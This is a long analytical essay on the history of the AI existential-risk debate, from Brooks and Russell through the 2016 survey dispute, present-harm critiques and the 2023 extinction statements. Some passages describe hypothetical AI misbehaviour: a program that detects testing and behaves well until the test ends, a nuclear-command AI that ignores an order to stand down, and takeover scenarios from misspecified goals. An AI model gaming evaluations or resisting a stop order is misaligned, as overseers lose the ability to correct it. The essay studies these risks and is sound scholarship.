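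In November 2014 Edge.org published *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and both Brooks and Russell commented on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thought some participants had misunderstood the argument they were criticising. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) suggested that these participants had not yet had time to read *Superintelligence*, the Nick Bostrom book that had most informed Hawking's and Musk's remarks.

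Russell stated his reply most clearly two years later in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016), written with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. They argued that the risk comes from giving a badly specified objective to a machine that is better than people at finding ways to achieve it, and "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". The result may be unpredictable and irreversible. They credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960.

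Suppose a hospital tells a program to minimise patients' average waiting time. A weak program rearranges appointments, and everyone is satisfied. A stronger one finds that the average falls fastest if the hospital turns away the patients whose cases take longest. It can reach this solution without malice, consciousness or any understanding of illness, because its objective gives no weight to patients' health. More ability makes the outcome worse here, because the stronger program can find harmful solutions that the weak one would miss.

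This fully answers the objection from malice and consciousness, but not all of Brooks's requirements. A program that turns patients away has to control admissions, and one that threatened humanity would have to control far more, while people who had noticed resisted it. That would take something like the understanding of people that Brooks listed, whether or not anyone calls it "understanding".

### Seven mistakes and a herd of horses

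Brooks responded to this argument in a September 2017 essay about mistakes in AI prediction (Brooks 2017). He quoted an unnamed proponent of the view that a machine told to make paper clips might convert all the matter it could reach into them. He replied that no such program could ever exist, because a machine clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had set it would also understand that it was causing those people problems.

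A superintelligent machine might well understand what people want, but that would help only if it also cared. The managers of a factory may know that their waste is poisoning a river and carry on because nobody pays them to keep it clean. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Brooks would need to show that making a machine good at understanding people also makes it act on what they want. That may be partly true of some ways of building AI, but he did not argue for it.

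Brooks made a good argument that superintelligence would not take people by surprise. He thought pessimists reasoned like screenwriters, who add one astonishing machine to an otherwise unchanged world. In *Blade Runner*, a detective uses a coin-operated payphone to call a robot he can barely tell from a woman. Brooks argued that superintelligence would instead arrive after a long series of lesser machines. Grumpy machines would come first, then belligerent ones, then murderous ones, and people would adapt along the way.

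This argument is a serious challenge to the idea of an intelligence explosion. It is strongest if progress is slow and early failures resemble later ones. Catching the mistakes of a program too weak to hide them is useful practice, but it prepares developers less well for a program that can. People also have to act on what they learn, and a company racing its rivals may not.

Much of the essay explains why Brooks expected slow progress. People who see a machine do one thing assume it has the general competence of a person who can do that thing. In 2017 a program could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park" but could not have said whether a Frisbee is edible. Words such as "learn" and "understand" encourage the mistake, because each covers many different human abilities and a program may have only a small part of one.

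People also see exponential growth where there is none. Brooks used to show sponsors that the music storage in an iPod costing about $400 had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPod on sale that year had 128. Once a player could hold anyone's music collection, few customers would pay for more. Brooks thought deep learning was a single jump after thirty years of work, and that no law determined when the next one would come.

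These warnings against careless extrapolation are sound, but they also apply to pessimism about machines. Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He took this as a sign that self-improving AI was far off, but programs passed that level within a few years. Brooks himself had begun his list of mistakes with the saying that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, and he thought the second half probably applied to AI.

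Brooks's observations about hardware have held up better. The US Air Force was still flying B-52 bombers built in the early 1960s, and new factories used control systems designed to imitate older electrical relays. One large manufacturer of such equipment aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. Brooks therefore called it a "nutty fantasy" that a paper-clip program could seize the world's resources while people still had to rewire factories by hand. The slow pace of hardware change makes a sudden physical takeover much less plausible. But he also noted that companies such as Facebook update their software almost hourly, so his argument is less reassuring about harm through finance, communications or other networked systems.

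He also objected to research that sought mathematical proof that an AI's goals match human ones. He argued that engineers could not even prove that a 1,000-line program was safe from hackers. People had lived for thousands of years with horses, which are stronger than people and have desires of their own, and "we had not a single theorem about horses". He may be right about proofs, but people control horses because people are better at planning, and Price feared that people would lose that advantage.

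Tony Prescott, a professor of cognitive neuroscience who directed a robotics centre at the University of Sheffield, thought people would keep that advantage by using AI themselves. In his January 2015 article *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind*, he argued that a hostile AI would have to outwit people and all their loyal AI systems together. He had already complained in *The AI singularity and runaway human intelligence* (2013) that the usual argument compares advanced AI with the wrong human benchmark. He gave the example of chess, where he said teams of people and computers beat either alone.

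Prescott's point weakens the picture of a lone machine facing unaided humans. But it assumes that the defenders' AI systems would be "loyal". If those systems come from the same makers and have been through similar training, they may share the fault that made the first machine dangerous. The example of the chess teams also doesn't prove that people will always have something to add, because a person who contributes less and less will eventually only slow the computer down.

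### The survey dispute of 2016

Both sides said the experts agreed with them. According to Scott Alexander (2015), in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, critics of the warnings at first said that only internet cranks worried about AI. After Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates spoke up, the critics said instead that no real AI researcher was worried.

Oren Etzioni, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle this with a survey. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for long records of important work in the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the results, based on replies from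 80 fellows (41%).

| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two groups together. In an article for MIT Technology Review that September, he treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

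Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was surprised to be counted among the unworried. In their reply, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. Bostrom had asked about it in his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity on balance or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell also denied that the two surveys disagreed about dates, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents thought even a 50% chance of human-level AI was more than 25 years away. They suggested that Etzioni's headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

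Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument on the main point. A predicted arrival date for superintelligence does not tell us how likely it is to cause harm, and most people would not ignore a catastrophe because it was due in 30 years. They compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change. They also recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. This example shows that an eminent expert who calls something impossible can soon be proved wrong. It does not show that sceptics are usually wrong, and the 95 predictions that Brooks cited are evidence against that conclusion.

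Their own figures also need careful reading. The 15% combines "on balance bad" with "existential catastrophe", so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. The joke headline about inevitability is accurate only if everyone who chose a date was certain, and the form offered no way to say "probably". Because 113 of the 193 fellows did not respond, the share of all fellows who expected superintelligence within 25 years could in principle have been anywhere from 3% to 62%. Dafoe was a research associate at FHI, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, according to FHI's notice of the exchange, so he was not a neutral party either.

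Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still thought that claims about risk should rest on data, and said of the argument's details that "time will tell". The two surveys show that in 2016 many leading researchers thought superintelligence was possible, few expected it soon, and a good number were still worried, but neither survey could measure how large the risk was.

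### Machines that are too dumb

Some of the people who dismissed superintelligence were alarmed about machines that already existed. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, had been warning about them for years. In *Danger, danger* (Times Higher Education, 2009), he said the danger was people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, not a Terminator taking over the world. He had spent six months reading US Air Force plans and believed that armed robots would soon decide whom to kill, and when. He said no software could reliably tell a civilian from a soldier or judge whether an attack was proportionate, as the laws of war require. He blamed the plans on a military view of AI "based on science fiction".

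Sharkey's interest in the ethics of robots had begun with a gentler example, the use of machines to look after children. The machines have the same fault in both cases. A robot that recognises a child's face may not recognise that the child is choking, but a parent who has seen it recognise the face may trust it to notice the choking too. Richardson had objected to robot carers because of the effect they would have on human relationships. Sharkey's concern about what machines fail to notice is a further reason to object, even if nobody minds the loss of human company.

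Winfield took a similar line about everyday software. At a public debate, he said the threat from AI was not an existential one, but that people should worry about "present-day, rather unintelligent AI", such as systems that decide on loan applications, according to Prospect's *Does AI pose a threat to society?*

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, turned this into a general argument in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). Like Richardson, he doubted that intelligence is a single scale. He argued that AI systems were brilliant at one thing and useless at everything else. The program AlphaGo beat one of the best human players at the board game Go in 2016 but could not drive a car. People who saw such a victory assumed that the winner must be clever in other ways, and trusted similar systems with jobs beyond their ability. A medical program, for example,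 might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it had never encountered. Bundy wanted designers to build systems that recognise when they reach their limits and warn the user.

Bundy expected the areas of competence to widen gradually but never to merge into a single general-purpose machine. He saw no need for engineers to build one, just as they had no need to build an artificial bird once they had aeroplanes and helicopters. This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it fits today's systems less well, because one program can now write code, discuss an illness and play chess, though not very well. These programs still make mistakes that no person of similar ability would make, so his warning about misplaced trust applies to them too.

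Bundy said that dumb machines threatened individuals but not humanity, except when they controlled weapons of mass destruction. In 1983 the US government proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, known as "Star Wars", in which satellites would detect Soviet missiles and lasers would shoot them down within seconds, leaving no time for a person to check the decision. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the war the system was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack, and people had stepped in to prevent retaliation. When Bundy's group met scientists from the British Ministry of Defence, the Ministry's scientists admitted that they agreed.

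The exception is more significant than it looks because it could lead to catastrophe without human-level AI, self-improvement or superintelligence, so most of Winfield's "ifs" do not apply to it. It would be an existential risk only if too few people survived a nuclear war for humanity to recover.

Bishop, who served with Sharkey's allies on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, called "Artificial Stupidity" an existential threat because he worried about escalation between machines. In 2011 two automated sellers on Amazon raised the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93. Two simple rules can produce such a spiral. If one program always charges 99% of its rival's price, and the rival always charges 125% of the first program's, each round multiplies the price by about 1.24. A $100 book then passes $1 million after 44 rounds, although both programs are working as designed.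 South Korea had meanwhile installed robots armed with machine guns on its border with the North. Human operators controlled them, but Bishop feared that the North would respond with robots of its own, and that a minor incursion could grow into a nuclear confrontation.

The danger from machines that are "too dumb" is real, and the history of false alarms provides better evidence for it than anyone had for the danger from superintelligence in 2014. But the same failure can be described as "too dumb" or "too smart". The hospital program that turns away difficult patients is good at finding solutions but very bad at working out what the hospital wanted, so Bundy would call it dumb and Russell would call it competent.

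Bundy also claimed that the focus on superhuman machines was obscuring the threat from subhuman ones. He gave no evidence about attention or funding, and Hawking and Russell's 2014 article had mentioned autonomous weapons before discussing superintelligence.

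## Neglected harms and attempts to join the two agendas, 2016 to 2025

Social scientists complained in 2016, before Bundy did, that the focus on superhuman machines was drawing attention away from existing ones. They could point to software that hospitals, courts and police departments were already using.

### Crawford and Calo's blind spot

In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studies the social effects of AI, published *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* in the New York Times. She wrote that warnings from people such as Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from what she saw as the real problem, the sexism and racism in algorithms that already sorted people at work, at home and in the legal system.

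That October Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor, made a fuller argument in a *Nature* article, *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016). They pointed out that doctors, judges, banks and employers were already relying on AI, yet there was no agreed way to measure its lasting effects on people. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thought the real problem with computers was "that they’re too stupid and they’ve already taken over the world".

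Their evidence included an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The software was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. In Chicago, the police used an algorithm to predict who was likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that this made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime.

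Crawford and Calo thought the usual responses to such problems were useful but insufficient. Companies fixed faults after a public outcry, as Google did in 2015 when its software labelled a photograph of a black couple as gorillas. Some designers asked future users about their values, but they tended not to ask whether the system should be built at all. Public debate centred on thought experiments such as the robot apocalypse and the driverless car that must choose whom to kill. The driverless car dilemma offers little help in deciding whether the money spent on developing such cars would be better spent on buses.

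They proposed "social-systems analysis", the study of a system's effects on everyone it touches, at every stage from the first idea to regulation. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It recommended sending people with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as needing further care. Researchers had to know how the hospital treated asthma, as well as how the program worked, to explain the error.

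All this shows that there was little research on working systems in 2016, but not that worry about extinction was the reason. Crawford and Calo themselves quoted the head of IBM, who saw a $2 trillion opportunity in AI over the following decade. The millions that Crawford complained about were tiny by comparison, and companies had their own reason not to pay for studies that might find fault with their products.

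Many scholars nevertheless shared Crawford's impression. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics who study AI and its future, and reported that the dominant stories, including those about superintelligence, distracted and misled the public. The interviewees wanted more stories about everyday uses. Their opinions are informed, but the study did not measure what the public paid attention to.

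Crawford also had an explanation for the neglect. In a passage that Boing Boing quoted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom perhaps the biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator". She added that the threats had arrived for people who already faced bias.

This is a plausible account of what people overlook. A man who has never been refused a loan has little reason to wonder how the bank's software works. The account is a good argument for letting more people decide which risks to study, but it is no reason to dismiss the risks he does worry about.

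An article in The Conversation that October was harsher about motives, claiming that doomsday talk flatters technology leaders, who can see themselves as deciding the fate of humanity, and brings researchers generous funding. Its example of what could really go wrong was an AI in charge of US nuclear weapons that mistakes a reactor meltdown for a Soviet attack. The president tells it to stand down, but his voice is shaking, so it concludes that someone is coercing him and launches the missiles. The article blamed incompetence rather than an evil machine, but an AI that ends humanity because it disregards an order to stop is very close to what the Centre's founders feared.

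### A hospital algorithm that predicted costs

US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

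The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. The hospital automatically enrolled patients with scores in the top 3%. It asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile but below that cut-off.

If the scores were fair, Black and White patients with the same score would be about equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

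The cause was using cost as a stand-in for illness. Black patients in the study had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. If two people have the same diabetes and heart disease, but one lives far from a clinic and misses half her appointments, her care costs less. She therefore gets a lower score, and a nurse who might have helped her helps someone else.

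Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Few of the harms that critics of existential-risk research cite have been measured so precisely, and this one affected decisions about the care of seriously ill people.

The case supports Crawford and Calo's claim of a blind spot, because hospitals across the country had been using the software without noticing the fault. But unlike Crawford, the researchers blamed secrecy, saying that companies usually keep such algorithms private, so outsiders can document a disparity but seldom find its cause. This team had access to the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later outcomes.

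The case also has something in common with the warnings that Crawford criticised. The software was good at predicting costs, the task its makers had set, but that task left out what the hospitals cared about. Dafoe and Russell had described the same fault in more powerful machines. The case shows that intelligent people can choose a bad objective for an important system and fail to notice for years. It is not evidence that a machine would seize resources, because this algorithm only ranked patients and could not resist correction.

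### Early decisions and four separate differences

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made an early attempt to reconcile the two sides. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and thought their quarrel was a poor use of attention. He suggested dividing people instead into those who develop AI out of intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. Crawford and Price would then be on the same side, but they would still have to decide which benefits and dangers to put first.

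In October 2016 Cambridge opened a second centre for the subject, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Its director, the philosopher Stephen Cave, wrote *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) with Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, the executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that the two camps were wrong to see their subjects as disconnected. Policies, research directions and collaborations that begin now could greatly affect what happens later, so people worried about the distant future should care about them. People worried about the present could use the other camp's work on forecasting.

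If a regulator requires every maker of medical software to give outside researchers the kind of access that Obermeyer's team had, then ten years later it will have experienced inspectors and legal powers, and the industry will be used to inspection. If the courts instead decide that such software is a trade secret, a later government that wants to inspect a far more capable system will first have to overturn that decision.

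The argument holds for institutions but is less certain for technical knowledge. An inspector who has learned to check risk scores for racial bias will know little about testing a program that can detect when it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

A later Cambridge article described the problem of timing as the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot predict a technology's effects while it is easy to change, and by the time the effects appear it is often too late. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommended looking 5 to 15 years ahead, far enough to act before systems become entrenched but near enough to base predictions on current research.

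Carina Prunkl, a philosopher at Oxford, and Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cave's centre, thought the labels themselves caused some of the trouble. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for four separate differences:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI or much more advanced systems.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects or those much further in the future.
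- Certainty: whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study effects of every size or give priority to the largest.

All four are matters of degree, and a problem can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. The hospital algorithm and Price's furniture factory are at opposite ends of every scale, which is why the two camps look so far apart. A dictatorship that uses AI surveillance to stay in power indefinitely fits neither camp.

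| | Hospital algorithm | Permanent surveillance state | Furniture factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing software | Existing or slightly better software | Superintelligence |
| Impacts | Immediate | Immediate, and lasting for generations | Future |
| Certainty | Measured | Partly documented | Speculative |
| Extremity | Extra care for very ill patients | Freedom of a whole society | Human extinction |

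Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting the long-term effects of existing technology, such as irreversible inequality. They also used their scheme to explain the survey dispute of 2016. In their view, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and practical it already was to work on the risk.

Their scheme clears up misunderstandings, but people who understand each other can still disagree. They quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng's objection is about certainty, and a critic can accept all four distinctions and still hold it.

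### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix, who had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Centre, asked whether the camps could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People make such an agreement when they support the same rule for different reasons and leave the reasons aside. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did this when they agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from. Stix and Maas thought the method suited cases where a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent.

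Crawford and Tallinn might both support compulsory inspection of important AI systems without either having to persuade the other. Crawford might support it because it would expose discrimination, and Tallinn because it would give governments practice at controlling dangerous machines.

Stix and Maas took their evidence from earlier technologies. In 1975 biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar, California, and set shared standards for research that combined DNA from different organisms, which prompted a public discussion of the risks. In the 1950s and 1960s scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, which helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a public quarrel in 2003 between two specialists, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, reduced the field to a caricature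 and wasted a chance to involve politicians in its responsible development.

Three examples cannot establish that unity produces good policy. Communities may unite because their problem is easier, or because politicians are already listening. Stix and Maas had a stronger argument about timing. They expected AI policy to become harder to change as companies and the public settled on their views, and feared that a divided field would look like a set of interest groups. Two years later the camps were arguing publicly over whether to warn of extinction.

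The method also has a limit, because agreement on inspection lasts only until the inspectors have to choose what to inspect. If they have time for one system this year, they must decide between software that ranks hospital patients and a new model that might help someone make a biological weapon. They cannot choose without going back to the reasons they had set aside.

### From present harms to existential risk

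Other researchers made a stronger claim, that some present harms raise the chance of an existential catastrophe. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) used the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which is something that might not destroy humanity on its own but makes such a disaster more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead countries to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

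They drew a diagram of routes from existing AI to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, permanent dictatorship and a future AI with the wrong goals. An arms race between states, for instance, could both raise the risk of nuclear war and tempt developers to neglect safety. One of their routes, from social media to a pandemic, has five steps:

1. Social media companies earn money from advertising, so they set their AI systems to choose posts that keep people on the site.
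2. Posts that make people angry or afraid hold attention well, so the systems show more of them, including false claims about health.
3. More people come to distrust doctors and governments.
4. When a dangerous new virus appears, fewer people stay at home, wear masks or accept a vaccine.
5. The virus spreads further than it would have done and kills so many people that humanity cannot recover.

Each step is less certain than the one before. The companies' business model is well known, and false claims about vaccines did spread on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is harder to say how much of the distrust came from the AI systems, since people distrusted vaccines long before social media existed. The last step is by far the largest. COVID-19 was a disaster that humanity survived, and a virus would have to be enormously more destructive to prevent recovery.

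The argument depends on how likely the original danger is, because a risk factor multiplies a danger that comes from somewhere else. Suppose the chance of an unrecoverable pandemic this century is 1 in 1,000, and false information on social media raises it by a fifth. Social media has then added a risk of 1 in 5,000, which is large when everyone's life is at stake. If the original chance was 1 in a million, the same proportional increase adds only 1 in 5 million. Anyone who thinks the original danger is negligible will therefore think the same of the addition.

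The route avoids the objections of Brooks and Winfield because it needs no superintelligence, robot hands or self-improving machine. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen gave no probabilities. They thought relations between states might matter most, because these affected five of the six sources of risk in their diagram, but called any such comparison "speculative at best". They also left out most of the ways AI might reduce the same risks, for example by helping scientists design a vaccine, so their diagram cannot show whether AI makes humanity less safe overall.

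### Accumulative risk

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had mostly traced how AI could worsen other dangers. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), published in Philosophical Studies in 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the harms from AI could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh called the founders' kind of scenario, in which one superintelligent machine causes a sudden disaster, "decisive". Accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller harms weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

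An electricity grid shows how small changes can build up to a sudden failure. Imagine ten equal power stations, each running at 85% of capacity. If one breaks down, the other nine share its load and run at about 94%, and nobody notices. Now suppose demand rises over several years until each station runs at 92%. The grid still works, but if one station breaks down, the other nine would have to run at about 102%, so they would overload and shut down too. The same breakdown now causes a blackout because rising demand has used up the spare capacity that would have absorbed it.

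Kasirzadeh imagined something similar happening worldwide by 2040. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can attack through household devices from mirrors to refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. Nobody knows which emergency messages to believe, so governments struggle to restore order. Errors in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications make matters worse, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

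Each part of this scenario extends something that already happens. It is harder to justify calling the result "existential". Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replied that the modern world is much more tightly connected. COVID-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere.

The reply shows that a collapse could be worldwide, but not that it would be permanent. Engineers restart a failed grid, usually within days, and the world economy began to recover from the pandemic while the virus was still spreading. The connections that spread a failure can also bring help. The 2040 disaster would be existential only if something also stopped the survivors from rebuilding over centuries, and the scenario includes no explanation of what would stop them.

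Kasirzadeh accepted that nobody yet knew where the dangerous thresholds lie or how to calculate the risk, and proposed computer simulations as a next step. Kasirzadeh saw no inherent reason to think accumulative risk less plausible than a sudden takeover. That may be so, but sceptics doubt the takeover too, and Winfield's complaint about long chains of "ifs" applies to both scenarios.

The theory is more useful as a guide to what governments should watch. Kasirzadeh suggested central control of the most advanced AI, like that of nuclear materials, and separate regulators for areas such as finance and communications, which would share information about growing problems. A bank regulator may tolerate a faulty trading program, and a communications regulator may tolerate a wave of faked videos, but only someone who sees both will notice that the videos could set off the trading program.

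### What the joined agenda leaves open

These researchers showed that the two camps study connected subjects. The connection is clearest for surveillance, propaganda and arms races, which do harm now and could plausibly make a later catastrophe worse. Someone can therefore work on a present harm because of its long-term consequences, and the distraction argument does not apply to that work.

But almost anything that weakens a society could contribute to its collapse, including bad schools and high rents. If each of these is an existential risk, the term no longer distinguishes dangers that need special attention, and the low-bar principle would apply to every social problem. It is clearer to say that a harm contributes to existential risk and to estimate how much. Kasirzadeh allowed for a weaker version of the theory in which the result is only a catastrophic risk, and the evidence supports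 that version better.

The connection also doesn't settle how to divide limited money and staff. A foundation that can pay for ten researchers could have them examine hospital software, study propaganda during epidemics, or test whether advanced AI systems obey an order to stop. All three may bear on human survival, but the foundation still has to compare them, and nobody has the figures to do so. It must also decide how much weight to give people who are ill today relative to people who may never be born.

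In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch said that it took long-term risks seriously but objected to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives. It accepted much of what the Cambridge researchers said but kept its own work on present and near-future problems.

Critics like Crawford have another reason to be wary of the joined agenda. If present harms matter because they raise the risk of extinction, the harms that raise it most should come first. The hospital algorithm denied help to very sick people, but it would rank near the bottom because it hardly affects humanity's survival.

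## The quarrel over extinction warnings in 2023

Until 2023, attempts to join the two agendas appeared mostly in academic journals. In late 2022 the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that showed millions of people what a language model could do. A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text how to continue a passage, which also lets it answer questions and write computer code. Within months the public quarrel that Stix and Maas had feared had begun, with both camps arguing in newspapers and lobbying governments.

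### Two statements and a summit

The first warning was an open letter in late March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit Tallinn had co-founded, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the companies would not. The letter asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and whether to build "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

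The second warning was a single sentence. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no request for these companies to stop or change anything.

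In November the UK government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not mention extinction, and they said that bias, privacy and fairness also needed attention.

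### What the critics said

The pause letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, and four of the paper's authors objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking machine-made images and text so that people can recognise them. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the data that companies take without permission, and the growing power of a few people. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data, and a say for the people AI affects most, such as workers traumatised by filtering the output of these systems. They also blamed longtermism, the view that improving the distant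 future is a key moral priority. Social scientists later studied longtermism as an influence on the field.

They also complained that talk of powerful digital minds shifts blame from companies to machines. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan because of her postcode, the bank should answer for it, because the bank chose the software. Price's furniture factory has owners too, so his argument is compatible with holding them responsible.

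The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) replied that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges". The institute had supported the European Union's AI law and limits on autonomous weapons. Gebru and her co-authors went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter raised propaganda and job loss and called for companies to be liable for harm, but it did not mention exploited workers or stolen data.

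Others made similar complaints. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute warned against science fiction "dressed up as science". In June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Price quotes it, the editorial compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that hides the real issues. It added that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

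Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, put the case to a wider public in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, fake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accused company laboratories of using "junk science" to direct regulators towards imaginary dangers. They also compared language models to giant Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers, and denied that the models could reason. That comparison has held up poorly, since these models now solve hard mathematical problems, but more capable software does not make harms such as wrongful arrests less serious.

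### Four claims in one complaint

The critics were making several claims at once, and these need different evidence.

The most common claim was that warnings of extinction take attention from present harms. In Drage and McInerney's *The Future of Life Open Letter*, the Cambridge researcher Eleanor Drage recalled a BBC programme on which the other speakers kept asking whether everyone was going to die and would not let her discuss discrimination. She also said that work on equality and AI received much less money than work on existential risk. Her story describes only one programme, and a difference in funding does not show that one field took money from the other. Researchers later used experiments and records of public attention to test whether the warnings distract from present harms.

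*Nature*'s claim about investment is plausible, because a machine that might overpower humanity sounds like one that could also make its owners rich. But the pause letter asked companies to stop training their best models, which would have delayed their profits. Investment rose after ChatGPT appeared, but investors had by then seen the product, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed.

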